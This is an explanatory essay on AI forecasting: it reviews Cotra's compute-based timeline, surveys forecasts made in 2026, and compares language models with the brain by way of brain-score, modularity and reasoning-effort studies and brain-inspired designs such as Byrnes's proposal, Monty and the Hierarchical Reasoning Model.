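By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Alexander's February 2026 review compares the original assumptions with what happened. He thinks she was right about the most important thing, that AI would improve mainly because developers used more computing. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were also close, so in 2020 she had foreseen an enormous boom in data centres.

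Cotra expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Alexander, who drew on a 2025 analysis by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. These rates are 0.56 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, close to the values in the two columns of the table above.

Roughly three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3 times. The rest of the error came from physical computing, partly because companies began to run each training job for longer.

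Her main evidence on algorithms was one paper, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. But halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so her estimate would have been much too low even without the adjustment. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

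Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the forecast, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two inputs gives a date so close to current opinion. The measured growth rates are real evidence, but the agreement is much weaker evidence because current opinion may be wrong too.

Alexander also credits some early critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and had mentioned, almost in passing, that the evidence for algorithmic progress was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that Cotra used fixed values for uncertain inputs. Her use of fixed values helps explain why she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

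Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that the date would be earlier than 2050, but notes that no new approach has replaced the training of large networks. He sees only one notable break in the trends since 2020, which came around 2024, when developers began to let models do much more computing while they work on an answer. He thinks this break was too small to count as the change Yudkowsky had in mind.

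### Objections to the review

A published reply to Alexander sides with Yudkowsky on this. Each model before GPT-5 took about a hundred times as much computation to train as its predecessor. GPT-5 took perhaps ten times as much at most, yet progress did not slow down. The reply treats this as a new idea changing the relationship between computation and ability, which a forecast based on training computation can't anticipate. Others answer that the gain was roughly a one-off, because adding computation when a model is used soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

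The reply also rejects Alexander's defence of the stranger anchors, which is that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and removing them barely changes the result. It objects that if a procedure yields an estimate based on the nervous systems of ancient worms, its more sensible-looking estimates should be distrusted too. Rough calculations work when each guess is slightly wrong in a random direction. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically combine to an error of a factor of less than five. A guess about something the forecaster doesn't understand can be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with others doesn't help.

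David Schneider-Joseph makes a more specific objection, which Alexander published in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the learning algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI in 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

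Cotra assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, which makes them 256 times more efficient, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, in 20 years. An estimate of 2.5 orders therefore can't be right in both 2000 and 2020, and the comparison with kidneys doesn't show which year it fits. At half an order of magnitude a year, choosing the wrong year would move the date by about five years. Alexander called the point "sufficiently interesting" and asked whether everyone had missed it.

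The critics doubt that a date can be estimated from the brain's computing power, but they don't claim that a machine has to use the brain's method, so neither objection saves the argument from ignorance. But the objections weaken the claim that the forecast would have succeeded with a better figure for algorithmic progress, because even with that figure it might have been right only by luck.

### Forecasts in late 2026

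Leading forecasters now mostly extrapolate from what AI systems can do, and few base their forecasts on the brain. Their dates differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported slightly earlier dates again. It also estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

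Others expect comparable milestones later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives its forecast in the title. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lee's Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI: AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining it. Readers discussing the AI Futures Project update also cited medians from Kokotajlo and the forecasting site Metaculus.

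| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | February 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | AGI, once most of the panel agrees that it exists | 2050 |

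All of these are forecasts of performance. The panel's date may be late partly because it depends on members agreeing that AGI has arrived. A member who thinks real intelligence requires working the way the brain does could deny that AGI exists long after machines match human performance.

The newer forecasts are as sensitive to their inputs as Cotra's was. METR found that changing one number in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which determines whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete comes faster than the last, could move the forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain over working without it doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold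 speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, must therefore rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, it would take about 15 months.

The group also extrapolated from task length and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for more confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

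## Language models compared with the brain

AI systems already do advanced reasoning, so forecasters can extrapolate from what they do. Engineers borrowed the idea of a network of simple connected units from neuroscience, but they did not base the design of these systems on a theory of how the brain reasons. A language model is an artificial neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text.

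To make a reasoning model, developers add a training stage in which the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and receives a reward if its final answer is correct. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have taken the same steps, so training could have produced a method like the brain's or a completely different one.

### What the machines can do

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he guided the model towards the right approach and that it surprised him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far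 outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the logic.

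Progress on more ordinary work is easier to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

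The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

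### Predicting brain activity from a model

One way to compare a model with a brain is to give both the same sentences and try to predict the brain's activity from the model's. For each voxel in a brain scan, researchers fit an equation such as

predicted response = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *x* is the activity of one of the model's units and each *b* is a weight that they adjust. They then test the equation on new sentences. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the model's brain score.

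Fitting so many weights takes a lot of sentences. With fewer, researchers can use representational similarity analysis, which compares representational geometries directly. They measure how different the brain's responses to each pair of items are, do the same for the model, and check whether the two sets of differences come in the same order. Here is an invented example with three objects:

| Pair | Difference in the brain | Difference in the model | Difference in weight |
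|---|---|---|---|
| Kite and balloon | 1 | 0.2 | 190 g |
| Kite and brick | 4 | 0.7 | 2,300 g |
| Balloon and brick | 5 | 0.9 | 2,490 g |

The order is the same in the brain and the model, so the model gets a perfect score of 1. But kitchen scales would also score 1. Using more objects makes a match by luck very unlikely, since 23 objects make 253 pairs. The match could still have an uninteresting cause, such as both systems responding to weight or word length.

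Two common practices can make scores look more impressive than they are. Brain scans are noisy, so researchers estimate the highest score any model could get, called the noise ceiling, and divide the raw score by it. A raw score of 0.06 with a ceiling of 0.10 becomes 0.60. This correction is reasonable, but a score of 0.60 doesn't mean the model explains 60% of what the brain is doing. Researchers also often score every layer of a model and keep the best one. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from.

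In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) used both adjustments. They compared models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) with brain scans of 170 people thinking of creative uses for objects. Larger models matched the brain better in one of the two brain networks they studied, and models with more original ideas matched it better in both. The link was clearest before the models began to answer.

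However, a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned from a reasoning model's outputs correlated negatively with brain activity when people gave highly creative answers. Creative thinking differs from logical reasoning, and the model was small, but the result is a counterexample to the assumption that training a model to reason makes it more like a brain in every respect.

In most earlier comparisons, people read or listened to ordinary language. These comparisons are even weaker evidence about reasoning, because the language network hardly responds to the demands of logic. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites research that followed models through training. Their match with the language network correlated mainly with their grasp of grammar, and less with their knowledge of the world or ability to reason. A model could therefore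 predict that network's activity very well and still do very badly on Kean's puzzles.

### Forty-six tasks and four kinds of thinking

Brain scores only establish a correlation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) went further by interfering with the models to test whether tasks that use the same network in the human brain also use the same units in a language model.

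They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Of the 46 tasks, eight tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested reasoning about people. Each problem came with a near-identical partner that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each unit, the researchers calculated

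importance = (activity on the original − activity on the partner) × effect on the answer,

where the last term is how much a small change in the unit's activity would shift the model towards the right answer. Suppose a unit's activity is 3 for one sum and 1 for the other. If its effect is 0.5, its importance is 1. If the answer doesn't depend on the unit at all, its importance is 0, however much its activity changes. A decoder would happily use a unit of that second sort.

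Han and colleagues kept the most important 0.1% of units for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units important for both, divided by the number important for either. The overlap averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. If each task had 1,000 important units, two tasks from the same domain would share about 229 of them, and two from different domains about 58. Two random sets of 1,000 units would share only about one. So the domains are far from completely separate, even if some of the overlap arises because the reasoning units cluster in the same layers.

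The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's important units with their activity on the partner problem, and measured how much worse the model did on other tasks:

| Units disrupted | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
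| All domains | 25.9% | 2.5% |

With their language units disrupted, the models made grammatical mistakes but could largely still reason, much as S.A. and G.S. could still find the rules behind lists of numbers after losing most of their language. So a model that writes its reasoning in English may not be using its language units to do the reasoning.

Han and colleagues used GPT-2 to test whether the tasks grouped together only because they shared vocabulary, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention materials. GPT-2 is an older model that represents such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from each other. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the grouping, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways. Direct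 controls for similarity of meaning supported the same conclusion.

The evidence for the human half of the comparison is weaker. Many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner, and Han and colleagues describe their assignment of tasks to brain networks as well-motivated hypotheses. The assignment is most doubtful for the logic tasks, which the study places in the multiple demand network along with arithmetic and code. In scans by Kean and colleagues, whose team included one of the same researchers, hard deductive arguments did not activate that network more than easy ones. The preprint that describes a separate brain network for formal reasoning might still support grouping logic with arithmetic, because that network responds to both. But the models would then be expected to resemble that network on these tasks, not the multiple demand network.

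Han and colleagues suggest that models and brains might divide up work in the same way because both have to stop different computations from interfering with each other. For example, if learning some physics changes the units that handle grammar, the grammar may suffer. A brain also saves energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but that wouldn't explain the similarity, because nothing in a model's training penalises it for using more units.

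This is plausible, but it makes the resemblance weaker evidence that language models and brains work the same way. If any system that learns many different skills develops separate parts for them, finding those parts doesn't show how each one works. Two systems could both keep arithmetic separate from grammar and still add numbers in different ways.

### Comparing effort and errors

Researchers can also test whether language models and people find the same problems hard, without looking inside either. Arthur gave 120 people the beginnings and ends of short stories, and had them choose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers end up pretending that something was part of the act. The two explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance, and the second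 is better.

Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Arthur chose it because the stories contain no clue to how difficult they are. With deductive arguments, a model may have learned which forms are difficult, and could write more about those without searching any harder.

Arthur gave the same 160 questions to seven reasoning models and compared the number of tokens in each model's chain of thought with the average time people took. Longer questions also took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67, so the comparison had to remove the effect of length. If *A* is the correlation between tokens and human time, *B* between tokens and length, and *C* between human time and length, the partial correlation is

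(*A* − *B* × *C*) / √((1 − *B*²)(1 − *C*²)).

For example, with *A* = 0.60, *B* = 0.50 and *C* = 0.67, the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.41. The actual results, including those for a comparison model without reasoning training, were:

| Model | Partial correlation with human time | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 13% |
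| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | 0.20 | 4% |

Averaging repeated runs raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 0.41 to 0.55. Human times are also noisy, and after allowing for that, the best model accounts for about 35% of the variation that any model could explain. It is less clear that reasoning training is responsible for the match, because the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training, was not statistically reliable.

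Models and people also tended to get the same questions wrong. Across questions, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did, again allowing for length. People were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of those questions may have had ambiguous or mistaken official answers. In that case, the people and the model could have agreed because both had understood the story.

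Arthur's study extends work by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, who compared how long people took on seven other kinds of task with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In published replies to that work, Marin Dujmović doubted that it gave any deep insight into how the two systems reason, and Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that correlations without causal evidence can't support claims of aligned reasoning. Yueqing Hu questioned whether the length of a chain of thought measures effort at all. Hu's doubt has some support, since Arthur cites experiments in which models did better on certain tasks after producing meaningless filler tokens. Arthur accepts that reporting a match between human times and reasoning length is not a claim about mechanism.

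An arithmetic example shows why the critics are right about method. Suppose one person works out 719 × 41 by long multiplication, and another adds up 719 forty-one times. Both take longer than they would on 7 × 4, so their times correlate even though their methods differ. The problem 719 × 100 distinguishes the methods much better, because the first person finds it trivial and the second finds it exhausting. A correlation over many problems is good evidence of a shared method only if the set includes problems like this, which are easy by one candidate method and hard by another.

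The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, though outside that range it rose steadily with human time.

### The case for a difference in kind

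Lappin (2026) argues in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that models handle language differently from people and are mostly less efficient at learning to reason and at generalising. His evidence on language is more convincing than his evidence on reasoning and generalising. In one experiment he describes, people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded after seeing a picture. The picture hardly affected people's ratings, but it moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale, as happens to people's ratings when they read a text before the sentence.

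Lappin thinks that people cope with limited memory by filtering out what they don't need, while a model keeps everything available. This would also explain why models can beat people at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, where people lose track as more nouns intervene. A model that does better for this reason is, if anything, less like a brain.

Much of Lappin's evidence on reasoning comes from models that were already old when he wrote. He cites tests in which the model BERT did well on inferences like those in its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. In a test on scientific sentences, experts scored 89, non-experts 80, the best specially trained model 77 and Llama 2 only 52. In planning puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a set of points, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 got rapidly worse as the number of points grew, but nobody gave those puzzles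 to people. Lappin concludes from these results that models rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition and lack deep reasoning that works across domains.

As a claim about what machines can achieve, this has become less credible. No model could have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by recognising a problem whose solution it had already seen. Models are also improving quickly at practical research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

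The evidence still supports a narrower version of Lappin's claim, because models perform unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs its models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so this unevenness may come from how developers train models. It doesn't establish that the models lack a general faculty that people have.

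### Data and energy

People learn from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. It reported that training the 70-billion-parameter version, one of the six models Han and colleagues tested, took about 7 million hours of processor time at up to 700 watts per processor, while a brain uses about 20 watts.

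| | Person to age 20 | Llama 3.1 70B, training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 220 million | 11 trillion | 50,000 |
| Energy | 3,500 kWh | 4.9 million kWh | 1,400 |

The energy ratio depends on what one counts. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so counting the whole person reduces the ratio to about 280, while counting the cooling of the data centre would raise it again. After training, a model may use no more energy than a brain on the same task. A brain uses 0.2 kWh in ten hours of thinking, about as much as eight such processors use in two minutes. If the processors can do those ten hours of work in two minutes, they use about the same energy as the brain.

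The difference in data is harder to dismiss, though the comparison is not quite fair. A child also learns by seeing, touching and trying things, and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while the model learns far more facts than any one person knows. A better test would be to train a model on 220 million words and see how well it reasons. Even so, a 50,000-fold gap is large enough to suggest that brains learn in some way that current training does not reproduce.

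### Which kind of likeness

Language models perform like the brain on a large and growing range of problems, particularly those with answers that someone can check. They are not physical copies of the brain, and the evidence is mixed on whether they use similar methods. They separate language from reasoning, as people do, and do poorly on some of the problems people find hard, but they learn from vastly more text and don't filter what they take in as people do. Higher scores on reasoning tests won't settle whether the methods are similar, because a machine can improve by becoming less like a person.

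The main obstacle to comparing language models with the brain is now the difficulty of measuring the brain. Han and colleagues point out that researchers can follow information from a model's language units to its reasoning units, because they can record every unit and connection. To do the same in a person, they would need to record individual cells and rapid changes across the whole brain at once, which no instrument can do. Researchers may therefore work out how a language model solves the puzzle about the yellow block long before they know how a person does.

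## Proposals to build machines from the brain's methods

Some researchers hope to find the method a brain uses and run it on a computer, without copying any particular brain. This would require much less knowledge than whole brain emulation, because they could leave out most details of the cells that carry out the method. But they disagree about what the method is and how close anyone is to finding it.

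### Byrnes's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026). The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex and the cerebellum. He thinks its signals at first help the animal no more than chance would, and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth. In mice, for instance, a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

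The steering subsystem also guides what the rest of the brain learns. In an example Byrnes made up, a young bird's brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The learning subsystem tries out sounds until it produces something the brainstem recognises as good.

This division matters for forecasts because a learning algorithm can be far simpler than what it learns. Engineers wrote the procedure that adjusts the billions of connection strengths in a trained language model, but nobody understands most of those strengths. Byrnes thinks someone could likewise discover the cortex's learning procedure without being able to interpret an adult's cortex.

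He gives two main reasons to expect the procedure to be fairly simple. First, it has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Second, people invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems their ancestors faced, so the procedure must rely on very general regularities, such as the fact that things are often made of other things. The first reason is weak by itself, since a gigabyte has room for about 25 million lines of computer code. The second is better, but it is stronger evidence that the procedure is general than that it is easy to find.

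Byrnes also argues, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, that engineers can reproduce what a circuit does without knowing how it works. About 30 neurons in a crustacean's nervous system produce a rhythm, and neuroscientists with a complete wiring diagram still can't fully explain how. An engineer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes infers that human intelligence may be easier to reproduce than a worm's nervous system, because we know what an intelligent machine should be able to do, whereas any quirk of a worm's neurons might matter to its survival.

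The crustacean is a favourable example because mathematicians could already describe rhythms exactly. Nobody has a comparable description of how to come up with a scientific theory. A clear target also helps engineers who ignore the brain, as language models show. This argument therefore supports trying to match the brain's performance more than trying to find its method.

### The dispute over cortical uniformity

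The search would be easier if the whole cortex ran roughly the same algorithm, an idea called cortical uniformity. Learning how one patch of cortex learns would then explain much of the rest. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the idea as popular in neuroscience, though Byrnes himself says opinions differ.

Areas of the cortex differ in the number of cell layers they have, from three to six or more, in the shapes of their cells, and in what they connect to. One map divides the cortex into 180 areas. Byrnes compares these differences to different settings of the same program. His evidence is that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex. Nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic problems through small changes, with a useful program at every step, so he takes the gradual transition as a sign of variations on one algorithm.

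However, similar anatomy doesn't guarantee similar computation. In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, the same type of transistor makes up both the adders and the registers.

Byrnes expects the strongest opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution built parts of the mind for particular jobs. Specialised areas in adult brains don't settle the dispute. The language models that Han and colleagues tested consist of many nearly identical layers, but training still gave them separate units for grammar and for reasoning about people. A uniform cortex could develop separate networks for language and logic in the same way.

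Newborns should provide a better test of Byrnes's hypothesis, because useful behaviour produced by the cortex without any learning would refute it, but the experiments are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even when a behaviour is real, the brainstem might be producing it, or the baby might have learned it. A three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning may begin in the womb while the brain is still growing.

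Byrnes doesn't think his forecast depends on the cortex being strictly uniform. He accepts that a cortex with 50,000 different algorithms in different places could still learn from scratch. But such a cortex would make his hope of an early discovery much harder to defend, because understanding one area would reveal little about the others.

### From discovery to a date

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes writes that the new kind of AI will probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, but that nobody really knows.

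He expects it to need surprisingly little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. He estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra's lifetime anchor assigns to one human brain. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) explains how a machine could need less computation than the brain. A computer can calculate a rhythm directly with far fewer operations than it would need to simulate the 30 neurons that produce it.

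Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because companies could already afford that much computation. Byrnes replies that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. If he is right, cheaper computing won't bring the date much closer, and the trends Cotra extrapolated are of little use for predicting it.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks the new approach could go from seeming irrelevant to being far more capable than people in two years or less. In a detailed reply below the post, a commenter disagrees and expects weaker versions to appear first, probably combined with language models and running on large clusters of computers. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers took many years to arrive at it. A series of weaker versions would give forecasters a trend to follow. If Byrnes is right,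 they will see almost nothing until shortly before the approach far surpasses people, so a lack of visible progress is hardly evidence against him.

His proposal is also hard to test in the meantime. He says little about how the learning algorithm works, and he wishes people would stop trying to find out until they know how to make such a machine safe.

Byrnes's scepticism about language models is easier to check. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to what people already know. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against that limit, but it doesn't meet his standard for general intelligence, which includes founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

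### The Thousand Brains theory

The engineer Jeff Hawkins does propose a specific method. In his Thousand Brains theory, published with colleagues in 2019, each cortical column (a small block of cortex that runs through all its layers) learns its own models of whole objects. The column uses cells similar to grid cells to track where its input comes from in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. A column receiving input from a fingertip on a mug can then learn that the handle is below the rim, wherever the mug is in the room. Many columns sense the object at once and vote on what it is.

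*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, software based on this idea. Its learning modules each act as a column and exchange information in a common format. Each module has to determine which object it is sensing, where on the object its sensor is, and how the object is oriented.

As a simplified example, suppose that a module knows two objects, each with four features from top to bottom. A mug has a rim, a smooth wall, a handle and a base. A can has a rim, two stretches of smooth wall and a base. The sensor touches a smooth wall, which leaves six possibilities. It then moves down one step at a time:

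| Possibility at first touch | Expected one step down | Expected two steps down |
|---|---|---|
| Mug, upright, second feature | Handle | |
| Mug, upside down, second feature | Rim | |
| Can, upright, second feature | Smooth wall | Base |
| Can, upright, third feature | Base | |
| Can, upside down, second feature | Rim | |
| Can, upside down, third feature | Smooth wall | Rim |

If the sensor feels another smooth wall after one step, only two possibilities remain, both cans. If it then feels a base, the can must be upright. Voting can replace some of the movement. A second module whose sensor is one step lower would feel the second stretch of wall immediately, and the two modules could rule out the same four possibilities without moving by comparing what they sensed.

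Real objects are three-dimensional, so Monty has to track thousands of such hypotheses. It also uses its models to choose informative movements, much as a person might feel for a handle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty reliably recognised a varied set of complex three-dimensional objects and determined their orientation.

This is good evidence that the method works for recognising objects, but weak evidence that the cortex uses it. The researchers did not try to imitate neurons realistically, and the theory needs something like grid cells throughout the neocortex, not just in the entorhinal cortex. The project's claim that the same modules will work at any level of abstraction has not yet been shown, but it is not absurd. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine already answers questions about ordered lists by moving along positions in a learned structure, and a reference frame could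 hold Ann, Bea and Cat in the same way. But Monty would have to learn that structure for itself, which it does not need to do to recognise a can.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A more direct attempt at reasoning came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took three ideas from the brain: areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and signals travel in loops. Their model, HRM, has a slow module intended for planning and a fast module for details. In the standard setup for puzzles, the fast module updates twice, then the slow module updates once, and the sequence repeats. An outer loop can then send the result through both modules again, up to 16 times, and the model learns when to stop.

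The researchers tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% with 27 million parameters, while o3-mini-high, a much larger reasoning model of the time, scored 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many dimensions a system's activity effectively occupies. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along independent directions, the participation ratio is

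(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …).

The participation ratio is 3 when activity varies equally along three directions, but about 1.5 when the variances are 8, 1 and 1, because most of the variation then lies along one direction. After training, HRM's slow module had a ratio of 89.95 and its fast module 30.22, about a third of that. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. In data from Posani and colleagues, the ratio in higher areas of the mouse cortex was about 2.25 times that in lower ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and a similar pattern in two very different systems could easily have different causes.

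The organisation that runs the benchmark then tested which parts of the model mattered. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on puzzles that were not publicly available, which is impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Changing one part at a time on the public puzzles gave these results:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
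| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow one refinement in the outer loop instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on examples from the 400 puzzles in the test | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |

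The hierarchy contributed little, since a transformer, the standard type of network in language models, scored only five points below HRM. Even that gap may be due to HRM doing more computation than the transformer, a point Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) also make in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*. They tried adding another nested level to HRM and two related models and found no consistent benefit. However, they had so little computing power that hardly any version solved a puzzle, so it remains unclear whether another level would help.

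The two modules don't perform their intended roles either. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with each module while HRM was running. In Sudoku, the slow module held the developing solution. In mazes, mainly the fast module held the route until the final step. A single-module network, applied repeatedly, did slightly better than HRM at Sudoku.

Rodrigues and Kang could also decode facts such as whether a Sudoku grid broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy. Removing the directions of activity that their decoder relied on did no more harm than removing random ones, so the model apparently didn't need the information in that form.

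The outer loop did help, and loops were one of the three ideas Wang and colleagues took from the brain, but engineers had already used such loops for years. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses attribute much of HRM's success to these loops. The Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters, outperformed HRM without a hierarchy. According to ARC Prize, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

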